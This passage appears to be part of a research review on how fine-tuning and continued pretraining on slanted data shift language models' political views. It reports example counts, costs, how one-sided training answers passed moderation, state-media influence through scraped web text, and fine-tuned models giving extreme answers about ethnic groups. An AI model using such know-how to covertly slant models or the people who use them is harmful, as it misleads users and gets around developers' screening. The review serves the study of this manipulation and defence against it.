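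Training on Alpaca alone moved Llama-2 somewhat to the left, so the mixtures should be compared with a model trained only on Alpaca, not with the original. Because the number of partisan pairs stayed at 1,000 throughout, the experiment shows that 1,000 partisan examples still have an effect when mixed with a large amount of ordinary data, but not that 2 per cent would be enough in a small dataset, where it might mean only 20 examples.

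Graham and colleagues found a larger effect from diluting the partisan data with neutral examples. They retrained GPT-4.1 on their economics answers mixed 1:1 with general assistant data. The left-leaning version kept about half of its shift, which was still statistically significant in all ten topic areas they tested. The right-leaning version kept a significant shift in only two. Much less neutral data may have been enough to have a visible effect because they used 200 partisan examples, compared with Chen and colleagues' 1,000, but the models, subjects and tests also differed.

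### Why so few examples can work

A hundred answers about gender can't teach a model conservative economics, so the model probably already knows how to argue for both sides, and fine-tuning changes which side it takes by default. This is a political version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to the hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with users. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the evidence usually cited for it: about 1,000 examples can be enough to make a base model behave like an assistant, and the changes appear mostly in stylistic words.

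Simple arithmetic shows why selection could be so quick. Suppose a model answers in one of two voices, left or right, and each training answer is k times as probable in the right-leaning voice as in the left-leaning one. An ideal learner working out which voice to use would multiply the odds of the right-leaning voice by k after each example, or by kⁿ after n examples. Before fine-tuning, 17 per cent of Llama-2's answers on the economy were right-leaning and 83 per cent were left-leaning, odds of about 1 to 5. If k is 1.5, ten examples raise the right-leaning share to 92 per cent. Fine-tuning is slower because each update changes the weights only slightly, but the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many opinions the model would express in the new voice.

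If this is right, a few examples in the prompt should have much the same effect as training. Graham and colleagues tested this by putting five of the training examples in the original GPT-4.1's instructions. On new economics questions, right-leaning examples moved the model 0.22 to the right, compared with 0.23 after fine-tuning on the full set. Left-leaning examples moved it 0.22 to the left, compared with 0.26. The original model could therefore already produce almost all of the trained behaviour on economics. On other subjects, the right-leaning prompt had much less effect than fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may do more than select a voice there.

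Researchers have also shifted models' politics without fine-tuning, by directly changing their internal calculations. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes shifting a model's political answers in several languages by changing the output of selected attention heads, small components that relate words to one another, while the model was running. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) reports a single direction in one layer of a model that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text of each kind, this direction ranks them correctly 94.5 per cent of the time, and strengthening or removing it changes what the model writes. A model that already contains such a direction needs only a small adjustment to its weights to use it differently.

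Teaching a model a new task can take more data. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 150 to 2,000 examples to label news articles as left, centre or right. Before fine-tuning, it scored 52 out of 100 on a measure that averages accuracy over the three labels. The score fell to 33 with 150 examples and 25 with 300, then rose to 69 with 1,000 and stayed there with 2,000. A small dataset can therefore make a model worse at a political task. But matching a particular set of labels is a different problem from taking a side, so these results don't establish how many examples it takes to change a model's opinions.

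Some results fit the selection explanation poorly. Llama-2 already gave right-leaning answers to 48 per cent of immigration questions, so if training had favoured its right-leaning voice, its answers on that topic should have shifted first. Instead, training on right-leaning answers about gender shifted its answers on the economy, where right-leaning answers had been much rarer, and added none on immigration. Either the model doesn't have one right-leaning voice for all topics, or the training taught it something besides which side to take, such as a more moderate tone.

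In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers ended up far from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and had no clear liberal or conservative lean. If training had given each model the politics that Americans associate with its region, their answers should have diverged.

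In Kamal and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3's social score on the Political Compass Test changed significantly in every task after training on control data, and in 75 per cent of tasks after training on the data whose political effect they wanted to test. They concluded that the scores changed regardless of content. That can't fully explain Chen and colleagues' results, because the same procedure moved models in opposite directions depending on which side's answers they learned from. But any kind of fine-tuning can disturb a test score, so a small shift is hard to interpret without a control fine-tune.

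*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the general hypothesis for never properly defining terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and points out that on many tasks models keep improving with large amounts of further training. It proposes measuring how much extra information, in the form of a program, a given model needs to perform well. For the tasks it tested, reaching the best performance from a pretrained model typically took megabytes to gigabytes. A hundred IDEOINST pairs come to well under a tenth of a megabyte of text, so by that standard taking a political side is a very small change, at least for a model that has already learned to answer questions.

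Fine-tuning could shift a model's political opinions by selecting among views it has already learned or by teaching it new political content. Selection better explains how quickly opinions shift, but it doesn't explain as well which topics shift and how far.

### Whether larger models are easier to move

Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are more vulnerable. They compared GPT-2-XL (a 2019 model with 1.6 billion weights), Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion) and GPT-3.5, which they assumed was the largest, though OpenAI has not disclosed its size. GPT-3.5 ended up with the most partisan scores and GPT-2-XL with the least partisan. After right-leaning training on the economy, for example, they report shifts of nearly 1.0 for GPT-3.5, about 0.7 for Llama-2-7B and about 0.5 for GPT-2-XL.

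Besides size, these models differ in their pretraining data, post-training and fine-tuning. The two Llama-2 models are the closest to a fair comparison because they share the same training data, and the larger one moved less overall. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger model starting further left, so it had little room to move further in that direction. It moved more when they pushed it right, but it also had further to go.

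Later work doesn't settle whether model size affects the shift. Graham and colleagues used the same training files on GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3. Right-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 0.19 on other topics, and Gemma by only 0.04. Left-leaning answers moved them to the left by 0.17 and 0.09. GPT-4.1 is probably the larger model, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size, and its fine-tuning service may work differently from the researchers' own Gemma training. Kamal and colleagues found that Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights gave similar results to each other, but they mainly tested whether scores changed significantly, not how far they moved.

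It's plausible that larger models' political opinions are easier to change, but this isn't established. Prompting experiments offer some indirect support. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models in the same family can respond more strongly when the prompt gives them an explicit ideology, particularly one opposed to their usual lean, but it covers too few models to generalise about size. Larger models also tend to start further towards the libertarian left, according to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which gives them more room to move right. A good test would train several sizes of one model family on the same pairs and compare them on questions that they all initially answer the same way.

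### What 100 or 1,000 examples cost

OpenAI charges for supervised fine-tuning by the number of tokens in the training data, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. An IDEOINST pair has a short question and an answer of under 100 words, so 200 tokens per pair is a reasonable estimate. Three passes over the data would then use 60,000 tokens for 100 pairs and 600,000 for 1,000 pairs. The table applies the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing* and assumes that OpenAI charges for every pass.

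| Model | Price per million training tokens | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $25 | $1.50 | $15.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | $8 | $0.48 | $4.80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $5 | $0.30 | $3.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | $3 | $0.18 | $1.80 |

Writing the examples is cheap too. Chen and colleagues published IDEOINST's questions but withheld the partisan answers to discourage misuse. Having GPT-4.1 write 1,000 new answers would cost between $1 and $2 at current prices. Testing the fine-tuned model properly could cost as much as training it. Asking a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 all 6,000 questions would cost about $12, not including the cost of a model judge. For comparison, the computing for RightWingGPT, which used a little over 5,000 pairs, cost nearly $300 in 2023.

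Access has become a bigger obstacle than price, at least at OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning service on the timetable given in its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and customers who hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The price list for fine-tuning includes no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 stop working on 23 October 2026, after which outside researchers won't be able to repeat the GPT-3.5 half of Chen and colleagues' study.

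Automated screening of the training data may not do much to stop those who still have access. Graham and colleagues' one-sided economics answers passed moderation because they were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. According to the blog of Tessl, a software company, business customers could also still fine-tune other companies' models, including Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

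None of this affects models whose weights are public. Graham and colleagues trained 16 adapters for Gemma 3 in about 1.3 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a high-end data-centre processor, or roughly five minutes each. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, each retrained model costs about 25 cents. Paschalides and colleagues showed that much older hardware can retrain smaller models.

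## Continued pretraining on slanted news and social media

A hundred instruction-response pairs can change a model's political answers partly because each pair shows the model what a political answer looks like. The newspaper articles and social media posts used in continued pretraining contain plenty of political argument but no such examples.

Continued pretraining on a text made of the words w₁ to w_T minimises the sum of −log p(w_t | w₁ … w_{t−1}) over all the words. If an article in a conservative newspaper reports that a new rent cap "drove small landlords out of the market", training makes "landlords" more probable after "small", and does the same for every other word in the article, including the names and dates. Training on an instruction-response pair usually counts only the words of the answer, and the experimenter has chosen answers that all take the same side. Slanted articles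 change the model's answer to "Do you support rent control?" only if what it learns about describing rent caps carries over to giving an opinion on them.

### Six corpora and two old models

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether political slant carries over in this way. They continued the pretraining of two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, neither of which is a chat model. GPT-2 writes text, while RoBERTa fills in hidden words and is mainly useful for classifying text.

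The researchers built six collections of text, or corpora, of roughly equal size: left, centre and right text from news outlets, and the same three from Reddit. They sorted the news by the ratings of AllSides, which classifies outlets by political lean. For Reddit, they used published lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums, and non-political forums as the centre. To avoid creating hateful models, they removed text that a classifier marked as potentially hateful. Each Reddit corpus had between 797,000 and 952,000 posts, or about 33 to 47 million tokens. They trained the models for up to 20 passes over the text.

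Feng and colleagues used the Political Compass Test to place the models politically. RoBERTa can't write a reply, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and looked at the ten most probable words for the gap. If the total probability of words such as "agree" and "support" was higher than that of words such as "oppose", they counted the answer as agreement, and a difference above 0.3 made it strong agreement. GPT-2 wrote a reply, and another model classified it as agreeing or disagreeing. In a check on 110 written replies from language models, 30 took no clear stance, and the classifier correctly labelled about 97 per cent of the other 80.

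Left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the left or the libertarian end, and right-leaning text moved them towards the right or the authoritarian end. The table gives the average changes for RoBERTa, on axes that run from −10 to +10.

| Source of the text | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit had more effect on the social axis because political arguments on social media are mostly about cultural issues, whereas news outlets often report on the economy.

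In the largest single case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, a shift of 6.00 points from the authoritarian side to the libertarian side. At the average weight of a social statement on this test, that is equivalent to changing about 13 of the 43 social answers from one extreme to the other. The averages in the table can't be the typical size of a shift, because this shift alone would bring the average for the three Reddit corpora to at least 2.00, even if the other two had no effect. Shifts in opposite directions probably cancelled out. Still, Feng and colleagues describe most of the individual shifts as relatively small. For scale, a shift of 0.90 on the economic axis is less than the effect of changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other.

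They then split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. In most cases the model trained on later text ended up further from the centre, which the researchers attribute to growing polarisation in American news and social media. But the comparison also varies the amount of text, because the later corpora were larger. The left-leaning Reddit corpus, for example, had 238,000 posts from before the split and 558,000 from after it.

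Two results went against the trend. On the economic axis, RoBERTa was further left after training on recent right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on older ones, and GPT-2 did something similar with right-leaning news. Feng and colleagues speculate that the models had learned the hostility to economic elites that some Trump supporters share with supporters of Bernie Sanders. If so, training on a partisan source can move a model away from that source's side, because the source's views don't all lean the same way.

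### More text did not make RoBERTa more extreme

Feng and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa what they called hyperpartisan by training it on more partisan text, with more passes over it. The model stayed close to the centre on economic questions, and its social score changed somewhat but did not approach either end of the scale.

One likely explanation is that the training rewards a model for matching its corpus. Suppose 70 per cent of the posts about gun control on a right-leaning forum oppose it and 30 per cent support it. The model that best predicts those posts opposes gun control 70 per cent of the time. Extra passes over the posts bring a model closer to that mix but don't push it beyond. A score of +10 on the social axis would require the most authoritarian answer to every social statement, and few communities are that uniform. An experimenter who writes instruction-response pairs can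 avoid this limit by making every answer take the same side.

The result is only partly reassuring because it comes from one small model that answered by filling in a single word, and Feng and colleagues call it preliminary. They warn that other attempts might succeed, and they chose not to release their most partisan models.

Even small political shifts affected other tasks. The researchers trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. Left-leaning versions were generally better at detecting hate speech against minorities such as Black people, and right-leaning versions were often better when the target was a majority group such as white people. Versions of each leaning were stricter about misinformation from the other side's media. The overall differences were small. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 86.0 per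 cent on misinformation, compared with 88.8 per cent for the original model. Neither task involved giving a political opinion, so the results are evidence that the partisan text had changed more than the models' answers to a questionnaire.

### Models of partisan communities

Some researchers have trained models on partisan text to learn about the people who write or read it. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) made a Republican and a Democratic version of GPT-2, using about 4.76 million tweets for each. They identified committed partisans by which politicians each user followed. A user counted as a Republican, for example, if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones.

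Jiang and colleagues used the two models to predict the results of a survey in which Americans had rated 30 people and groups from 0 to 100. Each model completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored each completion as negative, neutral or positive. By comparing the models' average scores, they correctly predicted which party's supporters gave the higher rating for 97 per cent of the items.

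Much of this accuracy may come from repeating the training data. When the researchers scored the original tweets mentioning each name instead of using the models, they got 28 of the 30 right. About 65 per cent of the Republican model's generated tweets and 70 per cent of the Democratic model's appeared in the training data. A model can reproduce a community's feelings about Joe Biden by repeating its tweets, without having a position on an issue that the tweets never mention.

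In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted language models to online news, television or radio and compared their output with national surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The models' predictions matched the survey answers better for people who followed the media more closely, as one would expect if the models had learned the views in the coverage.

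Both projects trained models on running text. He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, instead turned the CommunityLM tweets into instruction-response pairs. Each instruction asked for a liberal or a conservative perspective, and the response was a real tweet from that side. Only about 9 per cent of the tweets mentioned a person, place or organisation that the researchers' software recognised, so most instructions didn't name a subject. They trained a single Llama-2-7B chat model on both sides' tweets, so that the instruction would determine which side it took.

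He and colleagues then had the model write about issues such as lockdowns, abortion and guns, and compared its output with real tweets by liberals, conservatives and members of Congress. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all categories, where p is a category's share of the model's output and q is its share of the real tweets. The divergence is zero when the shares match. The table shows how often training brought the model closer to the real tweets. Each side of each issue is a separate comparison.

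| What the researchers compared | Closer after training | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Stance (for, against or neutral) | 15 | 32 |
| Emotions, such as anger and fear | 20 | 22 |
| Moral language, such as loyalty and fairness | 22 | 22 |

The tweets taught the model how partisans sound much more reliably than what they support. This is partly because the unmodified chat model's stances were often already fairly close to the real ones, while its emotional and moral tone was far from Twitter's and had more room to improve. Judging slanted training by tone can still be misleading, because a model can sound more conservative without taking more conservative positions.

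Political speeches state positions more openly than most tweets. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, further trained Llama Chat on the speeches of individual party groups in the European Parliament and retested it on EUANDI, a questionnaire about EU politics. The party-specific models moved substantially towards their parties' positions. Legislators usually defend a position when they speak in a debate, so their speeches are closer than news articles to what the model has to do on the questionnaire.

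### Chinese state media and Llama 2

Few recent experiments seem to have continued the pretraining of newer models on slanted news. The clearest example, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), concerns support for the Chinese government rather than a shift to the left or right. It used the base version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, partly because that model's original training data contained very little Chinese, and so probably almost no Chinese state media.

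They trained copies of the model on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted and that newspapers then published
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- ordinary web pages from a public dataset called CulturaX

The researchers saved a version of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. Because a base model isn't trained to answer questions, they then gave every version the same instruction training in English. They asked each version 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model that had received only the instruction training. If the extra text had made no difference, about half of each version's answers would have been judged more favourable.

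After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy. These results measure how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much, so they can't be converted into a lean score.

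The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable to the government, though less than the scripted news did. Some of the 80 per cent therefore comes from training on Chinese text in general, or on news about the same events, rather than from the government's own wording. Testing scripted articles alone could not have separated these effects.

The effect also depended on the language of the question. It was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, which shares fewer written characters with Chinese. Questions in English showed some effect too. A test in only one language could therefore miss much of a slant that the model learned in another.

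Waight and colleagues caution that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles the training of commercial models. They trained Llama 2 on the articles after all its other pretraining text, and models tend to retain recent material better. The articles also weren't mixed with other text, whereas Ceron and colleagues classified only about 5 per cent of documents in ordinary pretraining data as leaning left or right.

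Commercial models nevertheless show a pattern that fits the experiment. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX shared long passages with state-coordinated media, and up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned certain leaders and institutions did. When they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. This comparison can't isolate the effect of state media, because Chinese writing that the government had no hand in may also be friendlier to China than English writing is.

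### Running text compared with instruction-response pairs

Running text seems to require far more data than instruction-response pairs. Even if the articles in the Llama 2 experiment averaged only 300 tokens, 6,400 of them come to nearly 2 million. A hundred short instruction-response pairs, about 20,000 tokens in total, were enough to move a smaller Llama 2 model on several topics. Both were the smallest amounts the researchers tried, so less might have worked in either case. The gap is also narrower when measured in updates to the model's weights, about 100 for the articles and 20 for the pairs.

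The sizes of the shifts are harder to compare because the studies used different questions and scales. *PoliTune* comes closest to a direct test. In it, Agiza and colleagues found that unstructured text was less effective than instruction data at shifting the same models' opinions. This may be because running text lacks example answers.

A model trained on pairs can still answer questions afterward, but one trained on running text usually needs further training to learn or relearn how to hold a conversation, because the text contains none. Waight and colleagues showed that a slant can survive this later training, at least when the training is general and isn't meant to correct it. Ceron and colleagues found a close match between OLMo 3's pretraining data and the finished chat model, which also suggests that a slant can survive, though this is only a correlation. Neither result shows what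 would happen if a developer followed the slanted text with training designed for political balance.

These differences in content and in the need for later chat training come from the method, so they would apply to old and new models alike. Other differences probably come from the models. RoBERTa could answer only by filling in a blank, and the version of GPT-2 in CommunityLM had 124 million weights, less than a fiftieth as many as the smallest Llama 2. Such models may be too limited to turn slanted reporting into a consistent position on a new question. Llama 2 changed its answers after training on less than a hundredth as many documents as RoBERTa's Reddit corpora contained, although news articles are longer than Reddit posts and the test was different. Feng and colleagues found small shifts in 2023 and failed to produce an extreme model, but for these reasons their results are poor evidence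 that slanted news would have equally little effect on a current model.

People can also use running text to influence a model they have no access to. Instruction-response pairs are useful only to someone who can fine-tune the weights or get the pairs into a developer's training set. A government or media company can instead publish large amounts of text for free and wait for developers to collect it from the web. Waight and colleagues think the influence they found in commercial models has so far been mostly unintentional, but they warn that it gives governments another reason to control the press.

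## How far a shift spreads beyond the trained topics

A slanted newspaper covers nearly every political subject, so if a model is trained on one, the training data probably includes something relevant to any question in a political test. Testing whether a shift spreads therefore requires a narrower training set. In the IDEOINST experiments, training a model on answers about one topic changed its positions on others, but those answers were openly partisan. More recent experiments have used milder material, including business advice, opinions about country music and the names of sports teams.

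### Breadth and amplification

Breadth is the range of untrained topics on which a fine-tuned model's answers differ reliably from the original model's. To measure it, Graham and colleagues chose a set of topics, wrote prompts for each, and had GPT-4.1 score every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on prompt p, scored for topic k, is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

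where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers to the same prompt, usually five. If the original model averages 0.60 on a question about prison sentences and the fine-tuned model averages 0.35, the shift is −0.25, a move to the right by a quarter of the scale. The shift for a whole topic is the average over its prompts. A topic counts towards breadth if the 95 per cent confidence interval around that average excludes zero.

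Amplification is the shift from fine-tuning minus the shift from showing the original model some of the same examples in its prompt. If fine-tuning moves a topic by 0.20 and prompting moves it by 0.15 in the same direction, the amplification is 0.05. A value near zero means that the original model would already give such answers when shown examples of them.

A shift on an untrained topic is evidence of spread only if the topic was absent from the training examples. An economics answer that criticises carbon taxes also trains the model on environmental policy, so a later shift on the environment would be leakage. Graham and colleagues checked their datasets with a keyword filter and by hand, but no filter can remove every overlap. A model trained on answers that oppose government intervention in markets can apply the same principle to pollution limits, even if none of those answers mention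 pollution. Shifts on criminal justice or cultural taste are therefore better evidence of spread than shifts on the environment.

It also helps to train two models on opposite answers to the same questions, as Chen and colleagues did. If both models shift in the same direction, the cause is probably something the two training sets share.

### From economics to criminal justice

The main experiment used 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer says that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment. The left-leaning answer argues for taxing capital and wealth because the richest people own so much of both. The balanced answer weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost.

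Graham and colleagues also built training sets about music, practical business questions and workplace policy. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, with four passes over the data. The table shows the average shift on subjects other than the one each copy was trained on.

| Training answers | Number of examples | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.19 right |
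| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 left |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.14 right |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.13 left |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | 0.15 left |
| Conservative taste in music | 100 | 0.22 right |
| Progressive taste in music | 100 | 0.15 left |
| Balanced economics | 200 | 0.05 right |

The last three figures are averages over ten topics from another round of testing, in which both partisan economics models had shifted by about 0.20. Small differences between rows mean little, because the researchers trained only one model on each training set, and the confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

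A shift of 0.19 is about a fifth of the distance from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing answers. On the IDEOINST scale it would be about 0.4, far less than GPT-3.5's shift of 1.25 after right-leaning training on guns. The smaller shift is unsurprising, since the IDEOINST answers were more partisan and its test prompts asked for a distinct ideology.

Both partisan economics models shifted significantly on all ten topics, including health, education, personal relationships and history before 1900, and this breadth is more striking than the size of the shifts. The right-leaning model moved most on criminal justice (0.32) and least on cultural taste (0.13). The left-leaning model's shifts were more even, ranging from 0.15 on personal relationships to 0.23 on both health and history.

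Answers on everyday subjects such as holiday planning and food choices also shifted to the right, but answers to 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly moved. These 46 questions served as a negative control for the possibility that the model judge was scoring a dry, academic style as conservative. If it had been, the answers to them should also have scored further right.

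*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that shifts shrink as the test questions get further in meaning from the training data. The researchers trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a separate task that measures gender bias. Even the gender-bias task showed some effect. When the researchers instead trained models on invented documents about subjects such as factory farming and the gig economy, the models' sentiment changed only on closely related questions. This fits the earlier evidence that training on running text shifts opinions less than training on example answers.

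### Business advice and musical taste

The business and workplace sets imitate material that a company might use to build an assistant. The business answers cover portfolio allocation, revenue forecasts and pricing, yet they produced 73 per cent as much shift as the academic economics answers for the right-leaning set and 78 per cent as much for the left-leaning one. The workplace set produced 90 per cent as much shift as the left-leaning economics set, with a quarter as many examples.

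Graham and colleagues describe any slant in these sets as incidental to the task. That is accurate for the business advice but understates the slant of the workplace set. Its answers attribute women's higher departure rates to a systemic problem and call the use of an employee's chosen pronouns a baseline expectation of respect. Many American readers would recognise those answers as progressive. The set also has no conservative or neutral counterpart, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the set's politics from the effect of training on workplace advice of any kind.

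The music experiment is the best evidence against leakage. The model trained on conservative musical taste moved 0.30 to the right on criminal justice, even though recommending Johnny Cash has nothing to do with prison policy. The researchers had written the answers to suggest a type of person, a conservative, working-class American who prefers country music. The progressive counterpart prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. But some answers contain hints of wider values, such as advice to choose children's songs whose lyrics "aren't filthy".

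Another pair of music sets had a weaker connection to politics. One was snobbish about classical music, and the other was open to all kinds of music. The open-minded set moved GPT-4.1 left on all ten topics. The snobbish set had mixed effects, moving the model 0.19 to the right on personal relationships but 0.08 to the left on the environment and 0.10 to the left on politics outside the West. Graham and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for it inside the network.

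The tone of the answers also affected how far the shift spread. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style, keeping their content, the average shift fell from about 0.20 to 0.13 for the right-leaning set and from 0.19 to 0.16 for the left-leaning one. In a parallel experiment on food safety, training on advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine made GPT-4.1 much more credulous about alternative medicine and religion, although the advice was accurate. Even its answers about hobbies and games shifted, by 0.27 on the credulity scale, so those questions no longer served as a negative control.

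Graham and colleagues also asked the models 160 non-political questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose options such as right, clockwise and starboard 54 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original model and 39 to 42 per cent for those trained on left-leaning economics. Choices between east and west did not change. So part of what spreads may be an association with the words "left" and "right" themselves.

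### Why the balanced set moved right

Fine-tuning on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten topics, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the original model's views.

Another possible explanation is that a model trained to weigh both sides tends towards the middle, which means moving right if it started left of centre. GPT-4.1 started left of centre, averaging 0.54 on economics questions kept out of training, and the balanced set brought it to 0.50, the midpoint. The results for Gemma 3 fit this explanation. The balanced set moved its average on the other topics from 0.58 to 0.52, further right than the right-leaning set did (0.54).

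Neither explanation fully accounts for why the version in ChatGPT's usual style moved GPT-4.1 by less than 0.02, even though it contained the same balanced arguments, so the academic voice seems to be part of the cause.

The two economics shifts are about equal when measured against the original model. Measured against the balanced control, which was trained on the same questions and in the same style, the right-leaning model is about 0.15 further right and the left-leaning model about 0.25 further left. Left-leaning answers therefore had the larger effect once the effect of the training itself is removed.

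### Extreme answers

Averages can hide rare but serious changes. Graham and colleagues asked each model eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each, and a judge marked every answer as extreme or not. The original GPT-4.1 and the balanced economics model gave no extreme answers. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time, and the model trained on conservative musical taste did so 51 per cent of the time.

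Some of these answers are far outside the training material. When asked about Asian people, for example, the right-leaning economics model produced the claim that groups differ in behavioural traits for largely hereditary reasons. But the paper's list of extreme outputs also includes an answer that low-skilled immigration lowers the wages of native workers, which is a common position among mainstream conservatives. The 28 per cent figure therefore depends on what the judge counted as extreme. It also has a wide confidence interval, from 7 to 48 per cent, because it is based on only eight questions. The rate for single questions ranged from zero on gay marriage to 70 per cent on Jewish people.

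The left-leaning economics model gave extreme answers only 1 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that left-leaning training is safer. Most of the eight questions are about ethnic groups, immigrants or transgender people, where right-wing extremism is easier to express. Left-wing extremism is more likely to show up as a defence of political violence, which none of the questions covers.

Two larger sets of 85 prompts cover both sides. Many of them are worded to draw out an extreme answer, for instance by taking a bigoted claim for granted. The scores run from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

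| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The balanced model scored as high as the right-leaning one on the right-wing prompts, and the right-leaning model scored nearly as high as the left-leaning one on the left-wing prompts. Training on confident academic prose probably made all three models more likely to go along with any proposal in a prompt, since a new ideology can't explain these scores. Answers to the open questions are better evidence of a political change because those questions contain no proposals, and the balanced model answered them much as the original did.

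Style and subject also greatly affected how often the model gave extreme answers to the open questions. The rate fell from 28 to 2 per cent when the right-leaning economics answers were in ChatGPT's usual style, and it was 8 per cent for the right-leaning business advice.

### What prompting can and cannot reproduce

To measure amplification, Graham and colleagues used the same five-example prompts that had nearly matched fine-tuning on economics. The prompts also told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. Without that instruction, prompting had less effect, so fine-tuning would have looked more powerful. The results hardly changed across five random draws of examples. The table gives the shifts from one draw.

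| Topic | Right-leaning: fine-tuned | Right-leaning: prompted | Left-leaning: fine-tuned | Left-leaning: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (trained) | 0.23 right | 0.22 right | 0.26 left | 0.22 left |
| Criminal justice | 0.31 right | 0.11 left | 0.18 left | 0.19 left |
| Environment | 0.22 right | 0.11 right | 0.19 left | 0.15 left |
| Health and medicine | 0.18 right | 0.02 left | 0.24 left | 0.19 left |
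| History before 1900 | 0.22 right | 0.01 left | 0.22 left | 0.12 left |
| Average of ten untrained topics | 0.20 right | 0.01 right | 0.20 left | 0.15 left |

Outside economics, prompting reproduced about three quarters of the leftward shift from fine-tuning and almost none of the rightward one. The average amplification was therefore about 0.19 for the right-leaning answers and only 0.04 for the left-leaning ones. The paper's claim that fine-tuning goes further than prompting is true in both directions, but the gap is large only for the right-leaning answers.

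GPT-4.1 already leans left, which may explain part of this difference, since left-leaning examples push it further in the same direction. The prompting method may also push answers to the left. Five examples of snobbery about classical music moved the prompted model 0.19 to the left on criminal justice, while the fine-tuned model hardly moved there. If any set of examples has this effect, it would hide some of the influence of right-leaning examples and exaggerate that of left-leaning ones. Prompting with balanced economics answers would be a good check, but the only reported results are for economics questions, where those answers changed almost nothing.

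Describing a character spread the shift to other subjects less than examples did. Instructing GPT-4.1 to be an economist who emphasises market efficiency moved its economics answers 0.35 to the right, further than fine-tuning did, but its answers on other subjects took on an economist's tone more than a conservative's opinions.

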